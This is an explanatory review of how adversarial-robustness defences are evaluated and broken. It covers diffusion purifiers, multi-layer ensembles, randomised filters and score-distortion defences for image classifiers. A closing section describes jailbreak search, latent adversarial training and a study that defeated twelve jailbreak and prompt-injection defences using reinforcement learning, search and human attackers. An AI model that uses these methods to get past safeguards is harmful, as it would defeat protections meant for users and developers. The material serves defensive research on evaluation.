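The noise should mask the attacker's change, and the denoising should then restore a natural picture. Too little noise leaves the change in place, while too much destroys the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the diffusion time t grows, and concluded that the noise will "wash out" the change.

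However, the theorem doesn't show how much of the difference is gone by t\*. On the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t = 0.1. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, and a change of 8/255 becomes 0.063. After step 1, the change to any one pixel value is at most 0.184 times the noise's standard deviation. But if the attacker moves all 3,072 values by the full budget, the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images lie 0.184 × √3,072, or about ten, standard deviations apart. Somebody who knew the pattern could nearly always detect it through the noise. Whether the pattern still affects the classifier therefore depends on what the denoising network does with it.

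### Three obstacles at once

*DiffAttack* (2023), a paper on attacking these defences, names three problems that had defeated earlier attacks: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory and randomness.

The first comes from the length of the computation. As with PixelDefend, the gradient has to pass back through a long chain of network runs, here 100.

Memory is a problem because software normally computes a gradient by storing every intermediate value from the forward pass. The memory required grows in proportion to the number of diffusion steps. In one later study, a 40-gigabyte graphics card had enough memory for at most 20 steps.

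Finally, purifying one CIFAR-10 image uses about 310,000 fresh random numbers, so a change that fools the classifier in one run may fail in the next. The attacker can average gradients over many runs (EOT), but this makes the other two problems worse. A PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step runs the denoising network 400,000 times per image, not counting the backward passes.

BPDA with the identity as its stand-in avoids all this, but it is weak against DiffPure, which kept 81.40% accuracy in Nie and colleagues' own test. The likely reason, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), is that the identity is a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier, which makes substantial structured changes even to clean images, whereas blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image. The same study finds that purification seldom restores an attacked image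 to the original and more often smooths the perturbation into a more stable one.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues wanted a stronger test than BPDA, so they computed the gradient through the purifier with the adjoint method, which needs a fixed amount of memory however many steps there are. Let g_t be the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to x_t. The noise in each step doesn't depend on x_t, so it drops out of the derivative, and the chain rule gives

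g_t = g_{t−h} + ½hβ(t) · [ g_{t−h} + 2J_s(x_t)ᵀ g_{t−h} ]

where J_s is the matrix of derivatives of the score network. The attacker starts with the gradient at the purified image, g₀, and works up to t\*. Each update needs x_t, which the attacker has not kept. The adjoint method recovers it by running the purification itself in the opposite direction, from x₀ back up to x_t\*, with the same random numbers.

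This is exact in continuous time, but the solver, the program that computes the path, takes finite steps. A step up evaluates the score at a slightly different image from the one the step down used. The recomputed path therefore drifts from the real one, and the derivatives are taken at images the purifier never produced. Nie and colleagues noted that the gradient would be close to the true one "if the SDE solver has a small numerical error".

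### The original claims

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" tested DiffPure against AutoAttack on 512 random test images, using 20 draws for each gradient. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, over 5 points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy ranged from 40.93% to 44.39% across three classifiers.

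DiffPure isn't tied to one norm, so it also seemed to defend against a wider range of attacks than adversarial training had. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 70.0% against ℓ∞ changes, 70.9% against ℓ2 changes and 55.0% against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their brightness. A network adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm had accuracies of 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% against the same attacks.

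When they replaced the random denoising process with an equivalent one that adds no noise, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence, but in hindsight it could also mean that randomness makes the attack's gradient worse.

### Differentiating a shorter process

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker builds a copy of the purifier that fits in memory, with, say, 10 steps instead of 100, and differentiates it directly. The resulting gradient is exact for the copy but approximate for the real purifier. The evaluator then tests the finished adversarial images on the real purifier.

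Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 draws per gradient, on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. AutoAttack left 63.60%, nearly 17 points more than PGD with surrogate gradients. The effect was small on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 kept 38.71% at 4/255, compared with the 40.93% claimed. However, Lee and Kim could run only 20 PGD steps there.

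The accuracy of another purifier, GDMP, fell further, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with surrogate gradients. At each step, GDMP also pulls the picture back towards the input to preserve its content. Without this pull, its accuracy with surrogate gradients was 38.44%, so the pull had also preserved the attacker's change.

Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it lowered accuracy under attack. The classifier alone had 69.03% accuracy, compared with 58.24% with purification at t\* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t\* = 0.2. Nie and colleagues had reported that the two defences reinforce each other, but their attacks used adjoint gradients.

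### Errors in the exact gradient

Checkpointing solves the memory problem without approximating the gradient. The attacker stores only the 100 intermediate images, about a megabyte for CIFAR-10, and recomputes everything else one step at a time during the backward pass. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients on a larger classifier and measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%, compared with the 71.29% reported by Nie and colleagues and the 51.13% from Lee and Kim's method.

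Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, inspected the checkpointing code behind several published attacks and found mistakes in all of it:

- The solver and the checkpointing code kept track of time in different number formats. The rounding differences built up over the steps, so the rerun no longer matched the original. For one CIFAR-10 image at t\* = 0.1, the resulting error was as large as the true gradient.
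- Attacks on GDMP ignored the path by which the input reaches the output through the pull. On a test image, this made the error over 10,000 times the size of the true gradient.
- One attack ran the purifier in small steps but computed derivatives as if it had taken large ones.

They also found that the usual 10 to 20 draws per gradient left a lot of random error, which levelled off only at around 64 draws.

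With these faults corrected, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using 128 draws per gradient and only 10 attack steps. An earlier attack with supposedly exact gradients had reduced it only to 62.11%. But Lee and Kim's attack, which used approximate gradients and many more steps, had already reduced it to 46.84%. The programming errors therefore explain why some later attacks did badly, but the original 70.64% accuracy is due more to the adjoint method.

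MimicDiffusion generates its purified image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so an attacker can influence the result only through the guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, and standard software doesn't differentiate through a gradient by default. The published evaluation therefore attacked with a meaningless gradient and reported 92.67% accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing derivatives, accuracy was 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 runs.

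### One run, the worst run and the vote

All the DiffPure figures so far come from purifying each finished adversarial image once and checking the answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk, because an attacker whose image fails can submit it again, and DiffPure will purify it using new random numbers.

Suppose an adversarial image fools the defence in 20% of runs. A single run then classifies it correctly 80% of the time. If the evaluator makes ten runs and counts any error as a success for the attacker, the defence succeeds only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the defender instead makes ten runs and takes the majority answer, counting ties as correct, the answer is right over 99% of the time. For an image that fools 60% of runs, the defence succeeds 40% of the time on a single run, 0.01% when any error counts, and about 37% with voting. Voting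 therefore helps only against changes that fool a minority of runs.

Kassis and colleagues scored DiffPure in several ways. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the earlier results for comparison.

| Gradient | Draws per gradient | Classifier | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 20 | WideResNet-28-10 | one run | 70.64% |
| Surrogate process | 20 | WideResNet-28-10 | one run | 46.84% |
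| Corrected exact gradient | 128 | WideResNet-28-10 | one run | 48.05% |
| Corrected exact gradient | 10 | WideResNet-28-10 | any error in 20 runs | 30.86% |
| Corrected exact gradient | 10 | WideResNet-70-16 | any error in 10 runs | 17.19% |
| Corrected exact gradient | 10 | WideResNet-70-16 | majority of 10 runs | 39.45% |

The last two rows come from 100-step attacks, so the difference between 48.05% and 39.45% doesn't mean that voting lowers accuracy. The effect of the gradient is clearest in the fifth row, since Wang and colleagues' code gave 36.91% under the same scoring. On ImageNet at 4/255, with 16 draws per gradient and 8 runs for scoring, one classifier's accuracy was 12.11% for the worst run and 29.69% for the vote. Another classifier's was 21.09% and 32.81%.

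Kassis and colleagues describe voting as a partial but meaningful gain, though it is a gain only in comparison with the worst run. Lee and Kim had found that combining up to 40 purification runs raised accuracy on clean images by as much as 8 points but left accuracy under attack about the same as with a single run. Ten votes also require a thousand passes through the denoising network for every image, and Nie and colleagues already considered a single purification too slow for real-time use.

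The right score depends on the threat model. The worst-run score suits a login system that allows repeated attempts, and it falls further with every extra run. A deterministic classifier gets the same score under all three rules. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scores 73.71%, and DiffPure scores well below that under all three, though it keeps much more accuracy than an undefended classifier if the attacker gets one try or the defender takes a vote.

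### Does the attacker need a special method?

Wang and colleagues argue against averaging gradients over all runs, because only some runs have a weakness the attacker can exploit and the others distort the average. Their attack, DiffHammer, therefore concentrates on the vulnerable runs. Kassis and colleagues reply that a correct average gradient already steers the whole purification process, and that refinements like this mostly hinder the attack. With corrected gradients, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy by 1.17 points, or 3 images out of 256. On GDMP, it did 8.6 points worse than the plain attack.

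It did better on the worst-run score for DiffPure, with 10.16% against 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to chance, which is possible with 256 images. But the difference may be real, because a method that looks for vulnerable runs should do well when one bad run is enough to count against the defence.

They also offer a theorem that the attack targets the denoising network rather than the classifier, making it produce adversarial pictures without changing its weights. The proof shows that averaging over enough runs gives the true gradient of the purifier's expected output, but not how far a change of 8/255 can push that output, which they have to determine by measurement.

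### Smooth changes outside the budget

Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel averages out over neighbouring pixels. Over a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the average noise in DiffPure's first step has a standard deviation of 0.04, while a shift of 8/255 shared by the whole block still measures 0.06 after that step. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack around such low-frequency changes. It passes the image through a chain of learned filters that spread each change over the surrounding pixels. It limits LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look, instead of setting a norm budget.

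Even with voting, DiffPure kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. With an adversarially trained classifier, it kept 0.78% on CIFAR-10. These changes to the images fall outside the 8/255 budget, so the results are evidence only against the broader claim that purification protects against unanticipated kinds of attack.

### New purifiers

In response to their own attack, Lee and Kim designed a purifier that makes eight passes, starting with little noise and ending with more, and combines ten such runs. Its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, 9 points higher than DiffPure's but below the 66.01% of an adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet it reached 42.15%, slightly ahead of adversarial training. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy under Square Attack was 89.38%, so the usual black-box check for masking would not have detected any, probably because randomness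 also disrupts trial-and-error search.

Other defenders have changed the diffusion model itself. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the robustness mainly to randomness rather than to the removal of the attacker's change, and proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial examples. This training makes the defence more dependent on particular attacks than DiffPure is.

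*TARO* (2026) tests its purifier against the low-frequency attack with 20 draws per gradient. A newer version of DiffPure scored 0.0%, while the paper reports that its own purifier stayed substantially more robust, including against adversarial images made using that version of DiffPure. As with DiffPure in 2022, the defenders ran these attacks themselves. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) still lists randomness and the computation needed for full gradients as the reasons such defences are particularly hard to evaluate.

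## Ensembles and filters whose gradients disagree

An ensemble combines the answers of several classifiers. If no single change to an image fools all of them, an attacker who follows the gradient of one gains little against the rest. This has seldom worked in practice, and Philippon and Gagné (2023) wrote in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Defenders have since looked for disagreement inside a single network, or trained for it directly. The best-known attempt had a reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, but a network built with its released code scored 11% under stronger attacks.

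### Four resolutions and many layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) was inspired by the eye, which makes constant small movements and so sees an object many times. The network receives four copies of each image, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side and then enlarged. Each copy gets fresh noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and slight changes in contrast and colour. The network, already trained on ImageNet, learns to classify the whole stack at once.

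They also attached a linear classifier to each inner layer. When an attack on the final layer changed its prediction from "dog" to "car", most of the earlier layers still predicted "dog". An attack on early, middle or late layers mostly affected only that part of the network. Fooling many layers at once should therefore be harder.

Averaging the layers' raw scores would let one badly fooled layer outvote the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the average with a rule called CrossMax:

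1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest of the resulting scores, and predict the class for which this number is largest. The released code uses k = 3.

Suppose an attacker has fooled the last of three layers, and the layers score an image for "cat", "dog" and "car" as (5, 3, 0), (4, 3, 1) and (2, 20, 0). Averaging the scores would give "dog" 8.7 and "cat" 3.7, so the prediction would be "dog". Step 1 subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives (0, −2, −5), (0, −1, −3) and (−18, 0, −20). Step 2 subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which adds 3 to each "car" score and leaves the others unchanged. With k = 2, each class then gets its second-highest score, which is 0 for "cat", −1 for "dog"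 and −2 for "car", so the prediction is "cat".

The rule also changes the gradient. In the example, the final score for "dog" depends only on the second layer. Raising the third layer's score from 20 to 21 does not affect it, and neither does a small change to the first layer's score. As the image changes, a different layer can start to determine the final score, which makes the gradient jump. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered this switching an advantage. K-winners-take-all had produced jumps in a similar way, by using a ranking to select which values count.

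### The claims and the check for masking

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their networks at 8/255 with the AutoAttack version for randomised defences. An ensemble of three networks, each with its own CrossMax, kept 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. A single network kept 53.12% and 46.29%. After brief single-step adversarial training, the three-network ensemble reached 78.13% and 51.28%. The best leaderboard entries at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%.

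"Ensemble everything everywhere" tested for gradient masking in a CIFAR-100 network by replacing the k-th highest score in CrossMax with a plain average. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. The paper argues that accidental masking is very unlikely because it would have caused a much larger drop. But the test attacked each version through its own gradient, so it could not show whether images made to fool the averaging version would also fool the CrossMax version.

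Fort and Lakshminarayanan also cited the appearance of the attacks as evidence. Following the gradient towards "apple" for 400 steps from a plain grey square produced a recognisable apple. With changes of up to 128/255, an attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. Adversarially trained networks also have image-like gradients, and the two researchers proposed that a model will be robust too if attacks on it usually make sense to people.

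### Taking the masking apart

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. Holding the random noise fixed made the surface much smoother, though a prominent local minimum remained. Averaging the loss over many draws of the noise also revealed a steadier slope, with some small spikes remaining.

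They then trained networks with the released code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. Each row of the table adds something to the attack in the row above, except that PGD replaces AutoAttack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made on a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
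| Gradients averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, tuned steps and a loss on the raw scores | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with an average in the attacker's copy caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. An average passes the gradient through every layer, so the attack pushes all the layers' predictions towards the wrong class together. Most of them are then wrong when CrossMax ranks their scores. EOT dealt with the noise, but needed up to 100 draws per gradient to do so properly. When an image counted as misclassified if either this attack or a similar one with adaptive step sizes succeeded, accuracy fell to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

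These figures come from only 100 images, so they have a sampling error of about 3 points. They also apply only to single networks without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the models behind their highest claims, so outside researchers could not attack the 72% or 78% version directly. But those versions use the same aggregation rule and were also measured with AutoAttack, which had overstated the single CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 50 points.

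Zhang and colleagues conclude that image-like gradients are not evidence of robustness, even though many robust models have them. The size of the changes to the image may explain the mismatch. The large changes that produce a drawing of an apple follow the broad slope of the loss, whereas the small changes in a robustness test, at most 8/255, are affected by its spikes.

### An error in the attack

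The first version of this evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total could reach 160/255. Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack, and the attackers acknowledged it and published the corrected figures above.

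*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger network that uses 54 layers. This is higher than 13.6%, but the two figures come from different networks and different attacks. The new figure is still well below the original claim of 46% to 48%.

Fort adds that some successful attacks may not be errors, a problem Bartoldson and colleagues had also encountered. At a lecture, he showed an altered image of a house that the network classified as a road, and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly picked the same ones as the network. This is weak evidence, since it rests on two images and a restricted choice, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial changes resembled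 the new class.

### DRIFT and gradient consensus

EOT works because the gradients from different random draws share a direction, which averaging brings out. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) aims to remove that shared direction. It places four small filters in front of a frozen classifier and picks one at random each time the classifier runs. Each filter uses two small convolutional layers to compute a learned correction, which it adds to the image. The defence takes 0.4 milliseconds per ImageNet image, while DiffPure takes 5 to 17 seconds.

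They measure how far two filters agree by their gradient consensus,

Γ(f_i, f_j; x) = cos²( g_i(x), g_j(x) )

where g_i is the input gradient of the loss when the image passes through filter f_i. Consensus is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- the usual loss on unaltered images, averaged over the filters;
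- a penalty on the squared cosine between the filters' own derivatives, sampled along random directions;
- the same kind of penalty on the derivatives of the classifier's raw scores, which also compares each filter with no filter at all;
- the loss of the worst filter on PGD examples made against the unfiltered classifier.

Guesmi and Shafique state a theorem that low consensus stops an attack made on one filter from working on the others. They argue in a proof sketch that the effect on another filter shrinks with the square of the cosine between the two filters' gradients. To first order, however, the change in loss is proportional to the cosine, so a cosine of 0.1 leaves a tenth of the effect, not a hundredth.

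A bigger gap is that an informed attacker can combine the gradients from all the filters. If four gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another, consensus is zero, but their average still makes an angle of 60° with each of them. A small step along the average raises the loss through every filter at half the rate of an equally small step designed for that filter alone. The average would cancel only if the gradients opposed one another, and a squared cosine penalises opposition as heavily as agreement.

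### How DRIFT fared in its own tests

Guesmi and Shafique tested DRIFT with four classifiers on ImageNet, using perturbations of up to 4/255. The attacks that did not account for the filters included PGD, several momentum-based variants, AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack. The adaptive attacks took 40 steps and averaged each gradient over five random draws. On a ResNet, accuracy was 84.66% without an attack, 53.78% under adaptive PGD and 50.12% under adaptive AutoAttack. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the figures were 80.48%, 56.74% and 54.90%.

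The paper's discussion highlights higher figures for the ResNet, 60.19% and 58.73%, from attacks that add BPDA. But the filters have exact derivatives, so replacing them with the identity only makes the attacker's gradient worse, and the lower figures from attacks without BPDA are the relevant ones.

More draws lowered them further. The table gives the transformer's accuracy under PGD.

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
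|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

Accuracy had not levelled off at 20 draws, so 38.57% is probably still too high. Random draws are also a poor way to average over four filters, because five draws miss at least one filter 77% of the time. An attacker who runs each filter once gets the exact average from four gradients.

Guesmi and Shafique say that DRIFT does not mask gradients but destroys their alignment, so that an attacker who combines them gets "noisy and incoherent signals". The distinction is slight, because Athalye and colleagues' category of stochastic gradients already covers a randomised defence like this one, even if each gradient is correct. The effect of the two alignment penalties also suggests masking. They raised the ResNet's accuracy from 3.70% to 53.78% against an attacker who used the filters, but only from 75.66%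 to 76.19% against one who ignored them. The penalties may have moved the decision boundary, but hiding the same errors from a five-draw attack would produce the same pattern.

Their main check for masking compared the computed slope of the loss with its measured change along random directions. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as a sign that the gradients were informative. But the gradient had a median length of 1.67, spread over 150,528 input values, so its typical slope along a random direction is about 0.004, and the difference was as large as the slope they were checking. The check also moved the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.01, while a budget of 4/255 allows about 6.

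All of these results come from Guesmi and Shafique's own tests. An independent attack using the exact average over the filters would be much stronger evidence.

### Misleading an attacker who sees only scores

Many online services let users submit an image and return the probability of each class. An attacker can estimate a gradient from these replies alone. Let f(x) be the lead of the top class over the runner-up, and u₁, …, u_m random directions. Then

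∇f(x) ≈ (1/m) · Σᵢ [ (f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ ] · uᵢ

for a small step μ. Square Attack does without the estimate. It tries a random change and keeps it if the lead falls.

Most defences against such queries add random noise to the input or the scores. If each reply has fresh noise with standard deviation σ, the average of N replies has an error of σ/√N, so a hundred repetitions reduce the noise tenfold. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, instead return f(x) + b(x), where the distortion b depends on the image but is the same for identical queries. Averaging repeated replies therefore doesn't remove it, and even with many queries the attacker's gradient estimate tends towards ∇f + ∇b rather than ∇f.

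The defence chooses the false probabilities so that the gradient they imply points as far as possible from the true one, measured by the inner product of the two. It is designed to limit the total change in the probabilities to 0.5, and it never changes the top class, so accuracy on ordinary images is unaffected. However, users who need the probabilities get distorted ones. On ImageNet the average total change was 0.58, which exceeds the limit because the defence rescales the probabilities after optimising them. Adding noise to the scores produced an average change of 0.26.

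On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 1,000 queries per image succeeded on 99.38% of images when the model had no defence, 80.52% with input noise and 30.71% with gradient confusion. On an ImageNet transformer, gradient confusion reduced the attack's success rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, though an earlier defence that also reshapes the scores reduced it further, to 26.74%.

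### How much the bias explains

A biased direction can still be useful. If it is θ degrees off, a small step lowers the lead by cos θ times as much as the best step of that length. Over ten CIFAR-10 images, Javeri and colleagues measured a mean angle of 25° to 28° during Square Attack, so a small step would make about 90% as much progress as the best one. They also prove that random search misjudges a very small step with probability θ/180, or about 15% at these angles. On ten ImageNet images, the mean angles ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, all below the 90° at which following the false gradient would stop helping.

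On CIFAR-10, the successful Square Attacks needed an average of only 11 queries against the defence, compared with 112 without it. Errors of this size should slow an attack down more than stop it, but the attack seems to succeed almost at once or get stuck, which suggests that the false scores also create local traps. The paper's theorem on gradient estimation doesn't prove that the attack needs more queries. It gives only an upper limit on how far the attacker remains from a minimum, and raising that limit weakens the attacker's guarantee.

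Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on the ImageNet transformer. EOT, which averaged ten replies to each query, succeeded on 24.04% of images. Pendulum, an attack from work on an earlier defence that reverses its search when progress stalls, succeeded on 30.12%. Worst-case attack success was higher against the two rival defences they tested, at 36.19% and 40.53%. These results confirm that averaging doesn't remove a fixed bias. But they provide little evidence about an attacker who plans around this defence, since ten identical replies contain no more information than one, and plain Square Attack had already reached 33.83%.

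Such an attacker could ignore the probabilities. Because the defence never changes the top class, an attack that uses only labels, such as the Boundary Attack, gets the same replies as from the undefended model. Javeri and colleagues tested only attacks that use scores, reasoning that these are generally stronger, which is true when the model is undefended and its scores are accurate.

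## Prompt search and fine-tuning attacks on language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. An attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount as they can a pixel, so gradient attacks work much less well on text than on images, even against a model with no defence. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can also retrain the model. Defenders have tried adversarial training against both jailbreaks and retraining.

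### Why the gradient only ranks tokens

The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The loss changes smoothly with these numbers, so the attacker can compute a gradient. Here the loss is usually −log p of a reply that complies with the request, and the attacker tries to lower it. If e is the embedding of the current token and E_v that of a possible replacement v, the linear estimate of the change in loss is

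ΔL ≈ (E_v − e) · ∇ₑL

This estimate lets the attacker rank every token in the vocabulary. But replacing a token moves the embedding a long way, and the gradient only describes how the loss changes nearby. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the current token is at 0, and the loss for an embedding e is (e − 0.5)². The slope at 0 is −1, so the estimate predicts that a token at 3 will lower the loss by 3 and a token at 0.8 will lower it by 0.8. In fact, the token at 3 raises the loss by 6, and the token at 0.8 lowers it by only 0.16. An attacker changing a pixel could take small steps and stop at 0.5, where the loss is lowest, but there may be no token with that embedding.

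Attackers use the gradient to shortlist candidate prompts and then run the model on each one. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to find a suffix of 20 tokens, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes and about 640,000 ways to change one token of a given suffix, so each step tries fewer than one in a thousand of those changes.

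Like language models, image classifiers with thermometer encoding took discrete inputs. Attackers could use BPDA against these classifiers because neighbouring codes represented neighbouring brightness values, but tokens have no such order.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that automated attacks typically succeed well under 100% of the time even on undefended language models, and that people still find jailbreaks these attacks miss. Removing the limit on how much an attack could change the input exposed Defense-GAN's broken gradient. That check doesn't work here, because attacks on language models usually have no such limit and still fail. A failed gradient search is therefore weak evidence that no harmful prompt exists.

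### Training against text, embeddings and activations

Adversarial training for language models has the same min-max objective as it does for images, but the defender has to choose where the training attack makes its changes. R2D2 changes the input text by running GCG during training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) reports that this took 6,558 times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training. Embedding-space training took 9 times as many. It changes the embeddings instead, where the attack can take small steps, as it can with images.

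Sheshadri and colleagues moved the attack further inside the model. They hoped that training on the hidden activations, which represent more abstract features, would remove harmful behaviour rather than just suppress it. Write the model as g_θ(f_θ(x)), where f_θ turns the prompt x into activations and g_θ turns those into probabilities for the reply. Each training prompt xᵢ comes with a refusal yᵢ and a harmful reply ỹᵢ. The attack and the training objective are

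δᵢ = argmin_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} L( g_θ(f_θ(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ )

min_θ Σᵢ L( g_θ(f_θ(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ )

In the first line, PGD searches for the small change in activations that makes the harmful reply most likely. In the second, training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite this change. The researchers attacked four layers at once, each with its own limit. They also tried an attack that only pushed the model away from refusing, without aiming at a particular harmful reply. Training against this untargeted attack gave much worse protection from some jailbreaks.

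The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded on Llama-3-8B, a model with published weights. The last column combines embedding and latent training, so it can't show how much each contributed.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
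| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (gradient search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On the older Llama-2, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, while using over 700 times fewer passes.

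These results are promising, but all six attacks are standard ones that nobody had adapted to this defence. GCG succeeded only 19.7% of the time on the original model, so its near-total failure on the trained one may partly reflect a weak search. Sheshadri and colleagues also jailbroke the trained model with prompts they found by hand. The limit ε applies only to the training attack, and a real prompt may shift the activations further.

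### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked twelve published defences. Some target jailbreaks and others target prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a document or message that a model reads while working for a user. Three of the defences add special wording to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four filter the text with a separate classifier, and two run a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Previously reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them.

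The team used four families of attack and chose whichever seemed most promising for each defence:

- Gradient attacks rank token substitutions, as GCG does.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on scores for its earlier attempts.
- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, for up to 800 queries.
- Human attackers, over 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes.

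Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two defences that train the model on known attacks. Search succeeded 96% of the time against a third such defence, MetaSecAlign, for which the previously reported attack success rate was 2%. Data Sentinel, one of the hidden tests, had missed almost no attacks in previously reported results, but reinforcement learning bypassed it in every trial.

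The team tested the prompt-injection defences mostly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars. The table compares the benchmark's own fixed attack with the search attack on two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt wording) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
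| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt wording) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so testing that combination could have made any defence look perfect. The study's main text reports attack success above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. That figure roughly fits Gemini but is too high for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting may have helped. Nasr and colleagues expect more attempts to break GPT-5 Mini too, though they didn't run them. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

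Human attackers did best. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both people and search attempted, while search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the humans because it counts a success by any person but only a single run of search. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than search. The team used a gradient attack on only one defence, the prompt-based RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend reinforcement learning, search and human attackers instead.

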